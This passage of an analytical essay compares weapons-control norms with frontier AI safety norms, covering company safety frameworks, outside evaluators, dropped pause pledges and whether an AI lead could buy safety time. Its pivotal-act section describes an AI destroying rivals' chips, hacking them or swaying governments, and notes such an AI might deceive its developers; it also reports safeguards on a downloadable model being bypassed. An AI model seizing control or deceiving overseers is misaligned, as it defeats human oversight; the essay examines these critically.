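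The public evidence is thin. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said on 17 February that the network had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart, far below the level at which it can identify a test. The event American officials cite had a magnitude of about 2.75. Documented Chinese tests at Lop Nur in the 1990s measured between 4.9 and 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026), so even the smallest moved the ground more than a hundred times as much. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found the strong compressional waves expected from an explosion, but noted that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

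The United States may also have secret intelligence. An American official declined to answer when asked about further intelligence for NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). A researcher interviewed in the same article takes the accusation seriously and suggests motives, such as developing low-yield weapons for a limited war. The Chinese case shows that Floyd overstated what his network can detect when he said in October 2025 that it would detect "any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025).

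By the treaty's thirtieth anniversary in September 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it. Tonga was the latest to ratify and the last Pacific island state to do so, but its ratification did not bring the treaty closer to entering into force. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, the association's director, Daryl Kimball, said that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards a test that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options.

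As of late November 2026, no country is known to have set off a nuclear explosion since Trump's statement. The United States did set off an explosion in Nevada on 30 September, but it used chemical explosives. NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American warheads, said the explosion would improve the detection of small nuclear tests, and Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links it to the suspicions about China. On 17 November the American military launched an unarmed Minuteman III missile, and the air force said it had scheduled the launch years earlier (as Cook (2026) reports in *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*).

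The moratorium nevertheless looks less secure than its long record suggests. In late 2025, both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). Kimball expects that a test by any major power would lead others to follow. In Granovetter's terms, the great powers may each have a threshold of one, meaning that each would test once one other had. A government that wrongly believed a rival had tested could then start the cascade just as a real test would. A way to settle such suspicions would therefore help more than ratification by another Pacific state. In October 2026, the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Such visits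 could partly substitute for the inspections planned under the treaty since 1996.

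## Have AI safety norms spread as the weapons norms did?

The table below compares the three weapons norms on five factors that might explain where each held and where it failed. The last row covers frontier AI.

| | Usefulness | Ease of verification | Critical states | Substitute | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Low for strong armies, higher against people who cannot retaliate | Good for declared stocks, poor for hidden ones | The United States and Russia joined and destroyed their declared stocks | Conventional weapons | Gassed soldiers and civilians |
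| Landmines | Modest for most armies, higher for countries that fear invasion | Weak, since members report on themselves | The United States, Russia and China stayed out | Partial | Maimed civilians |
| Nuclear tests | High in the Cold War, lower since | Good for large explosions, poor for very small ones | All the main testers stopped, though several have not ratified | Simulation and laboratory experiments | Fallout, mostly before 1963 |
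| Frontier AI | Very high for businesses and armies | Poor so far | No shared rule binds the United States and China | None of equal value | Some harm to users, no catastrophe yet |

Usefulness is the explanation that best fits the record, since governments mostly kept their promises when they were giving up little. Governments used gas again in wars against people who could not retaliate, five countries left the landmine treaty when they feared a Russian attack, and the two biggest nuclear testers stopped as the Cold War ended. The effect of substitutes is hard to separate from usefulness, because a weapon is less useful to an army that has an alternative. Simulation, the substitute for nuclear testing, also came too late to explain why the United States stopped.

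Verification explains the success of the weapons norms less well. The landmine treaty has the weakest inspections of the three, yet most of its members have kept to it. Inspections probably matter most when one country's cheating would endanger another. Croatia is no less safe if a distant country secretly keeps its mines, but US officials would worry about a secret Russian nuclear test. AI is more like nuclear testing, because one country's cheating could endanger others.

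Visible harm helped launch all three campaigns, but it hasn't sustained the norms. Casualties from mines were rising when the five countries left the mine ban treaty. A ban also doesn't always need victims. In October 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, although armies had hardly used them. The Red Cross had held four meetings of experts to make the case, and most people can easily imagine going blind. The United States opposed a ban at first, then supported a narrow one that still allowed lasers for aiming and measuring distance.

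Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness. Nuclear weapons are far more destructive than gas, but the governments that have them consider them too valuable to give up.

Three cases can't show which factor matters most. If each of the five factors were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the weapons cases cover only three. All three campaigns also succeeded at least in part, so a factor they share might be just as common among campaigns that failed completely.

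### How AI differs from a weapon

The most important difference is commercial. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies lead AI development and businesses around the world already use AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention handled a smaller version of this problem by prohibiting chemicals according to their purpose, so industry could keep using chlorine. The same approach might work for AI that helps people make poisons. It would do less about a system that its own developers cannot control, because the danger would come from the same general abilities that customers pay for.

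AI is also easy to copy. Inspectors can watch workers destroy a gas shell, but they could not confirm in the same way that a company had deleted every copy of a model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore concentrates on rules for developing AI with very large numbers of specialised chips, which look easier to verify. It also shows that there are few precedents. Since the Second World War, governments have made more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones for other weapons: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, since abandoned.

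A nuclear explosion is a fairly clear line, and AI has nothing comparable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compiles the lines that companies have drawn for themselves. A model reaches OpenAI's "high" threshold for biological risk if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model could cross one company's line without crossing the other's.

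The one difference that clearly helps is the small number of frontier developers, which means campaigners have to persuade perhaps a dozen companies and a few governments rather than nearly 200 states. But they need to persuade almost all of them, since a single careless developer could endanger everybody.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The closest AI counterpart to the landmine campaign is the campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, think a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible but that narrower limits may be possible. Autonomous weapons look like a natural candidate for such limits. Charities and human rights groups launched the campaign in 2013, and governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 in the CCW, the forum where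 landmine campaigners failed to get a ban.

The latest attempt failed on 21 November 2026, when the CCW's 128 members ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The CCW works by consensus, so either country could have blocked a treaty alone, but Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) names only Russia as having blocked it. Members instead agreed that a group of government experts would draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and the members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

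Only 30 states backed a ban on autonomous weapons in early 2020. By the middle of the Geneva conference, 98 favoured binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is about half the world's states, well above both the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to tip and the 60 or so states that supported the landmine ban in May 1997. However, Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a much weaker commitment than promising to give up a weapon.

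Part of the difficulty is that campaigners have followed the landmine model although the problem is different. Anyone can recognise and photograph a landmine and the injuries it causes. Autonomy is harder to show the public because it is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. A drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one with a remote pilot, and it leaves no characteristic wounds. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but it also makes the weapons sound like science fiction, which helps opponents who call regulation premature. But some weapons already select and attack targets without human intervention, such as the Harpy, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it.

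The campaigners' main legal argument is also less secure than it was for mines. A mine will never be able to tell a soldier from a child. Campaigners say the same of autonomous weapons, but engineers may eventually build some that make this distinction better than frightened soldiers do. The argument that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity would still apply to those weapons. A rule requiring human control over every attack would also avoid having to define a category of banned weapons. But it might protect people less than it seems to, because complex, fast systems can fail before an operator understands what is happening.

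Campaigners could take the issue out of the CCW, as Canada did with landmines. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left after one failed attempt there, while the campaign against killer robots had stayed for ten years. Leaving would have been risky in 2020, when there were few supporters and no government was willing to lead as Canada had. There are now many more supporters, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a treaty in Geneva.

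It is uncertain how much a treaty without the great powers would achieve. A country becomes safer by clearing its own mines, but it may become less safe if it gives up autonomous weapons while a hostile neighbour keeps them. The CCW does not rule out majority voting, but a treaty adopted that way would have the same weakness, because the outvoted powers could decline to join it.

### How company promises became law

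The safety norms of AI companies have spread faster, partly because a company can adopt one without waiting for governments to agree. METR proposed published safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September. Under such a policy, now usually called a frontier safety framework, the company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model comes close to having that capability, the company must protect the model against theft and limit what users can do with it. Stricter frameworks require the company to stop if those safeguards are not ready.

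At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. Publishing was the simplest part of the promise, and twelve of the twenty companies had done it by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM and Samsung had published only narrower documents. Six companies had published nothing: Inflection AI, France's Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu.

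The number of frameworks overstates how much they require of companies. All twelve describe some safeguards on release and some form of oversight, but only nine set capability thresholds, and only eight give conditions for halting a model's development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54 per cent.

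Legislators then turned part of this practice into law. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice gives them a way to show compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

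Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the company frameworks as a foundation for both laws and for New York's RAISE Act. A norm that a nonprofit proposed in 2023 thus became a legal duty within about two years, much less time than the landmine campaign took to produce a treaty. But SB 53 lets developers decide much of what their frameworks contain, and they have a reason to promise less if they must keep their promises. Anthropic has since written a separate document to meet its legal duties, which may leave it freer to change its voluntary policy.

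### The retreat from promises to pause

International efforts faltered first. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint statement that about sixty countries, including China, accepted. The statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and Britain complained that it did not deal adequately with national security, so the refusals were not simply a rejection of safety. Both countries, along with China, endorsed the declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

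The European Union has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, through an amendment that took effect in July 2026. Those duties concern uses such as hiring, so the delay has a limited effect on frontier safety.

Anthropic's policy change matters more. Until February 2026 the company described its framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean Anthropic would pause if necessary. The third version of the framework, published on 24 February, dropped that commitment. One executive explained that it made no sense for the company to make promises on its own "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

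Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also thought the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. The same problem arises with any norm that a party enforces on itself.

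Protection against theft by the most capable governments also became a recommendation for the whole industry rather than a promise by Anthropic. The old framework had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company, but the new one has only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. It kept its existing safeguards.

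Williams and Freund cautiously favoured the new policy. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and an earlier version already allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. If they are right, Anthropic dropped a promise without changing its practice. The promise still had some value, because releasing a dangerous model after publicly promising to pause would have hurt the company. Admitting to high risk in a report and releasing the model anyway will probably hurt it less.

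The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, and the company's leaders can overrule its safety advisers. The institute's reviewers fear a race to the bottom. The institute was founded to reduce large-scale risks and grades strictly (no company scored above C+), but the companies are open about these clauses.

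The companies still accept that developers should test their models and guard against catastrophe, but they now openly dispute that a company should stop when its rivals do not. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this is a dispute over the rule's validity, which tends to weaken a norm.

### China's part

China is a critical state for any norm meant to slow frontier AI development, since its best open-weight model was about three months behind the leading closed ones in December 2026. Chinese companies have taken little part in the norms described so far. Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments but had still not published a framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. None of the three has taken a public position on the European code.

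These companies answer mainly to the Chinese government, which has binding rules. Providers must remove unlawful AI-generated content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the content to the authorities. These rules let officials intervene, but they were not written to address catastrophic risks. The newer AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a government document that offers only guidance, calls for a database of AI vulnerabilities and for sharing information about risks with other countries.

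One of the institute's reviewers described leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity". That may be too harsh, because a government with this much power over its companies could impose a safety rule faster than a voluntary norm could spread among them. It matters more whether Beijing wants to limit China's frontier AI development. Its signing of the Bletchley and Paris statements doesn't show whether it does, since neither statement limited what anyone could build.

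Western companies have been careless too. The institute gave failing grades to China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and Europe's Mistral. Mistral came last even though it had signed both the Seoul commitments and the European code, so its signing them was evidently a poor guide to its conduct.

### Evaluators, a shelved model and a letter

Some companies have meanwhile let outsiders look more closely at their work. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove certain kinds of confidential information. The company had also signed a White House accord in which AI developers promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR,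 that allow it to redact confidential material and ask for delays.

METR's first results from this arrangement show both its value and its limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Few companies would have published that themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster.

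That may well be true, because the same information often shows both how dangerous a model is and how to build one. Readers of the assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR can publish its disagreement but cannot stop a model.

OpenAI provided the best example of costly restraint by a company. Reuters reported in September 2026 that it had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. OpenAI followed its own rule even though its competitors had not agreed to hold anything back. But the cost was limited, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that deceives its users is also a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to wait.

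Governments have also forced a halt. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release in June 2026. The suspension is evidence of what a government can do with legal authority over a developer, but it is weak evidence about whether developers have accepted a norm.

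Employees have become the most visible norm entrepreneurs. In July 2026, Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* on a joint statement by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. The statement later reached 1,171 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that automated AI research could move faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of that research.

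These are unusual norm entrepreneurs, because they work for the companies that the norm would restrain. It is as if engineers at landmine manufacturers had led the campaign against landmines. They know the technology better than outside campaigners do, and governments cannot easily dismiss them as ignorant or hostile to AI. But they asked a government, not their employers, for the ability to slow down later, and they did not ask for a slowdown now. One signatory, John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines, added that he would like AI companies to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the US government.

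Their employers have said similar things. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option to slow or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But all of them attach conditions. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and nobody has offered to stop first. Amodei has since proposed legislation, but he opposes a general pause.

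Granovetter's model shows why such offers may have no effect. Suppose that nine companies would each stop if the other eight did. Each has a threshold of eight, so none stops first, even though all nine would be content to stop together. A law or treaty that bound them all at once could solve this problem, but the result would be fragile. If one company started again, each of the others would see only seven still holding back and would start again too. Verification therefore matters much more here than it did for landmines.

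### Which stage have AI norms reached?

AI safety norms are at different stages. The norm that frontier developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish a policy on them has gone through something like a small cascade. It spread from one company to twelve in just over two years, and then into law in Europe and California. It has also changed what companies do. Anthropic and Meta say they have put most of their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI say they are still doing so or have started to. Chinese developers have mostly not adopted the norm, and Mistral has signed up to it but has not published a framework.

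Independent scrutiny is at an earlier stage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. Employee-like access is newer and rarer, and still depends on each company's consent.

The norm that a developer should stop when it cannot make a model safe has not reached a tipping point, and it has lost ground since 2025. Of the three norms, it also requires developers to give up the most. As with weapons, the restraints that have been accepted are those that require giving up the least. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a modest exception. It would be stronger evidence if a leading company held back a profitable model for many months while its rivals released theirs, but none has done so yet.

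## How would a lead in AI be turned into safety?

The leading AI companies won't promise to stop dangerous work unless their rivals stop too. People who favour decisive control therefore want a careful developer, or a careful group of countries, to get far enough ahead to make the others stop. In milder versions of the argument, the leader only has to be far enough ahead to slow down without being overtaken.

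### The argument for a decisive advantage

The ambitious version rests on six premises:

1. Very capable AI could destroy humanity if its developers do not make it safe.
2. Many groups will be able to build such AI, so even if the first group builds it safely, another will eventually build a dangerous system unless somebody prevents it.
3. Laws and norms will not prevent this in time.
4. A careful group can get far enough ahead to prevent it alone.
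5. That group's own AI will be safe enough to use for the purpose.
6. The group will not do something just as bad with its power.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Critch (2022) writes that he had heard a shorter version of this argument from dozens of people. They argued that because AI is dangerous and many groups could build it, the first group with safe AI should destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because the group could get help from governments instead. The shorter version omits the premise that laws and norms will fail, which is the main point of disagreement about pivotal acts.

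Critch's readers also questioned whether one dangerous project must eventually cause disaster. One reader suggested that the first safe AI could help people make vaccines quickly, deter attackers and settle conflicts. The reader later conceded that attack is often easier than defence and that less cautious projects might overtake a cautious one, but still thought that deterrence and coordination could work.

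Bostrom did the most to develop the idea that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest. He argued that such a project could form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which could then block dangerous projects everywhere. Whether a given lead is decisive depends mainly on how fast AI improves. Suppose two developers are three months apart and their productivity grows at the same steady rate. The leader is only about 1.2 times as productive as its rival if productivity doubles every year, eight times if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times if it doubles every week, because three months is then 13 doublings. That last figure is close to the 10,000-fold jump that Christiano thought a small team would need to outcompete the rest of the world.

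The case for a decisive advantage therefore depends on explosive growth, probably from AI systems that do most of the work of improving AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that this process has begun and that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress had already accelerated by then. The best score on the research group's capabilities index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. But neither source describes productivity that doubles every week.

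Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, engineers, minerals and allies also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI so powerful that none of these mattered any more. An advocate of decisive control needs an AI that is strong enough to overcome every other source of power and still obeys its owners. Such an AI may be possible, but the same jump in ability that makes a lead decisive also leaves little time to test whether the AI is obedient.

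### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky usually illustrates a pivotal act with an AI that destroys every GPU, the type of chip most developers use to train AI. He offers this as a rough guide to how powerful the AI would have to be, not as a plan. Critch lists other methods people have in mind. A company could use advanced AI to hack its rivals and erase their data, or send tiny robots to break their chips without hurting anyone. It could also run automated media campaigns to get its rivals shut down legally, or demonstrate a frightening power and threaten to use it.

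Destroying the chips once would not be enough, because governments would regard the company as an enemy and rebuild the factories. In the discussion of Critch's essay, one sceptic concluded that the company would need an AI able to defeat every army, and might have to become a world government. The plan then loses much of its appeal, because its supporters had hoped that a limited AI, built for one job, would be easier to make safe than a fully general one, and an AI able to take over the world and hold it would not be very limited. Others replied that the AI might win governments over with propaganda, or release microscopic machines that destroy chips and are hard to eradicate, though they did not present either as realistic.

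Critch objects to the intention to carry out a pivotal act as much as to the act itself, because a company would have to plan for years beforehand. Its staff would find it hard to trust other organisations, which would stop wanting to work with them. As the company grew, employees would start to suspect newcomers who had doubts. Rivals would hear about the plan from people who left, fear for their property and even their lives, and take more risks to win first. If the company obtained a powerful technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could stop them. And the AI that carried out the act might be deceiving the company about its goals.

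Critch thinks humanity should develop some ways to destroy hardware in emergencies, such as electromagnetic weapons that could disable the computers running an escaped AI, but he does not want AI companies planning to build them. He would rather the companies demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders early on, so that governments have evidence to act on. He later developed this alternative under the name "pivotal processes".

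Critch's critics doubted that evidence would be enough. One pointed to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments have not banned it worldwide, despite many proposals and some frightening results. A ban should be easier there than in AI, because everybody understands the danger of a plague and the research earns little money. The critic also observed that Critch lists the drawbacks of acting alone but never shows that persuading the major governments would be easier. Critch answered that the critic was still judging the decision to act alone without counting the harm done by years of planning for it.

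The critic is right that the comparison is missing, but he also gives no calculation for his own estimate that acting alone is more likely to succeed "by multiple orders of magnitude". Events since 2022 partly support each side. Officials have responded to evidence about AI, with laws in Europe and California and an American order that made Anthropic suspend a model within days. But no government has prevented a determined developer from building a dangerous system, and a worldwide ban still looks remote.

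A more moderate view is that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a responsible team which happens to be able to carry one out should do so. Such a team would compare the risk that its own AI is unsafe with the risk that somebody else builds an unsafe one while it waits. But several teams may be making this judgement at once. If five teams each have a dangerous AI, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a safe one, the chance that at least one of them acts is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41), and the first to act may just be the most confident.

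### Staying ahead without taking over

Critch noted with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to believe in pivotal acts. Anthropic says it builds frontier models because a careful company can improve the whole industry from inside it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to compete for staff. Anthropic also publishes detailed risk reports to help the public oversee all developers. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

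This is norm-building by a company that wants to lead the field. Amodei insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He does admit to "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds everyone up. He adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

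Amodei is judging his own company here, but some evidence supports him, since safety frameworks did spread from Anthropic to most of its main competitors. The method seems to work less well when a practice requires a large sacrifice. Anthropic itself has dropped its commitment to pause. A leader can show its rivals that a company can test its models and remain competitive, but it can't show this about pausing if they would overtake it.

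Others want a group of countries to hold the lead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and delay its adversaries. Its members would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that supported them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needs a comfortable lead over China partly for safety, because a country with a rival close behind cannot slow down at the most dangerous moment without risking its lead.

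Amodei now wants to combine such a lead with a deliberate slowdown. In his September essay, he proposes that companies first let in outside evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Governments would help them, because some kinds of coordination may be legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

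He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to study how to make models behave as intended. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

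### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose the leader is L months ahead, meaning that its rival will need L months to get to where the leader is now. If the leader slows to a fraction v of the rival's speed, the gap shrinks by 1 − v months every month. The rival therefore catches up after

L / (1 − v)

months. A three-month lead at half speed lasts six months. The table shows how a three-month lead works out at other speeds.

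| Leader's speed compared with its rival's | Months until the rival catches up | Progress the leader makes meanwhile, in months at full speed | Delay gained, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 25 per cent | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 50 per cent | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 75 per cent | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 90 per cent | 30 | 27 | 3 |

However much a leader slows down, the extra time it gains for safety work before its rival catches up equals its original lead. A leader that starts three months ahead and goes at 90 per cent of its rival's speed stays in front for two and a half years, but gains only three months over going at full speed. To gain Amodei's extra year or two in this way, a leader would have to start a year or two ahead.

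Even three months is optimistic, because a delay that long uses up the whole lead. To finish a month in front, the leader can delay for only two months. The rival may also speed up, for instance by using AI for more of its research. If it doubled its speed just as the leader stopped, it would catch up in six weeks instead of three months. The lead could also end immediately if someone stole a copy of the leader's best model.

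A leader could gain more safety from a month of delay by saving it for when its models first become dangerous, because that is when researchers have the most to learn from them. If AI systems can do much of the safety research, three months of delay might produce as much work as several years of human effort. But people would still have to check that work, and they would be relying on systems whose safety was in doubt.

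### How long the leads are

The lead among the top American companies keeps changing. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch AI's index, scoring 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to the news site ProPakistani. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Fable 5.1 was still better at software engineering. By 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Two weeks later Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were level (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*).

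The record rose 13 points in about five months, or two to three points a month, so a lead of one or two points amounts to less than a month of progress. The leading systems are also still far from decisive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

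Companies also have stronger, unreleased models. Parekh reports OpenAI's own scores for how badly its models predict text, where lower is better. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 0.76 and an unreleased model about 0.73. But each company calculates such scores on its own data, so outsiders can't use them to tell which company is ahead.

The lead over China is longer but hard to measure. Raschka's figure of 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was for 3 December. The gap was 64 days on 4 November, when the developer, Moonshot, published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. On this measure the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was already selling access on 23 October, when the gap was about 52 days. Willison adds that, on a different index, Kimi beat Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and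 Google's Gemini 4 Argon and lost only to Claude Opus 5.5.

Other tests show a larger gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of the best open models at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, but at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. Barry put the gap in hacking skills at six or seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, so private tests may be the better guide.

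If these figures are roughly right, a company that slowed down alone could delay for a few weeks before its rivals caught up. If all the leading American companies slowed down together, their nearest rivals would be Chinese, and they could delay for two to ten months. They would gain far more time by agreeing with each other than any of them could gain by beating the others. This is a problem for a strategy whose appeal is that it needs less agreement. Even ten months is less than the year or two that Amodei wants, so his plan also requires either a slowdown in China or a longer lead over it, for which he relies partly on chip controls.

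### A five-month head start against hackers

Anthropic has already used a lead for safety once. In the spring of 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. Because Anthropic expected other developers to produce similar models soon, it gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 security flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

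The head start lasted about five months. By late September the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities that anyone can download. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get round its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a reason to stress the difference between their models, but Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 dangerous. The model built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by analysing security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

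The head start was worth having, since every flaw that defenders fixed in those months was one fewer for attackers to use. But the Firefox results suggest it did not solve the problem, because attackers with a capable model can now exploit a flaw in the short time after a fix is published and before it reaches people's computers.

Anthropic also limited the model's release without slowing its own development. It released Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 around the start of September. The episode is therefore good evidence that a leader can use a few months to strengthen defences, but not that a leader will hold back its research, which the argument about giving up part of a lead for safety requires.

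### Why a bid for control meets resistance

Even a well-meaning attempt to get ahead can make enemies. Ngo (2024), who worked at OpenAI at the time, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking" in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. He means that its members, whether or not they are selfish, tend to do things that increase their power, such as raising large sums of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and keeping research secret. He thinks they do this more than most campaigners because they feel unusual urgency and focus on persuading elites.

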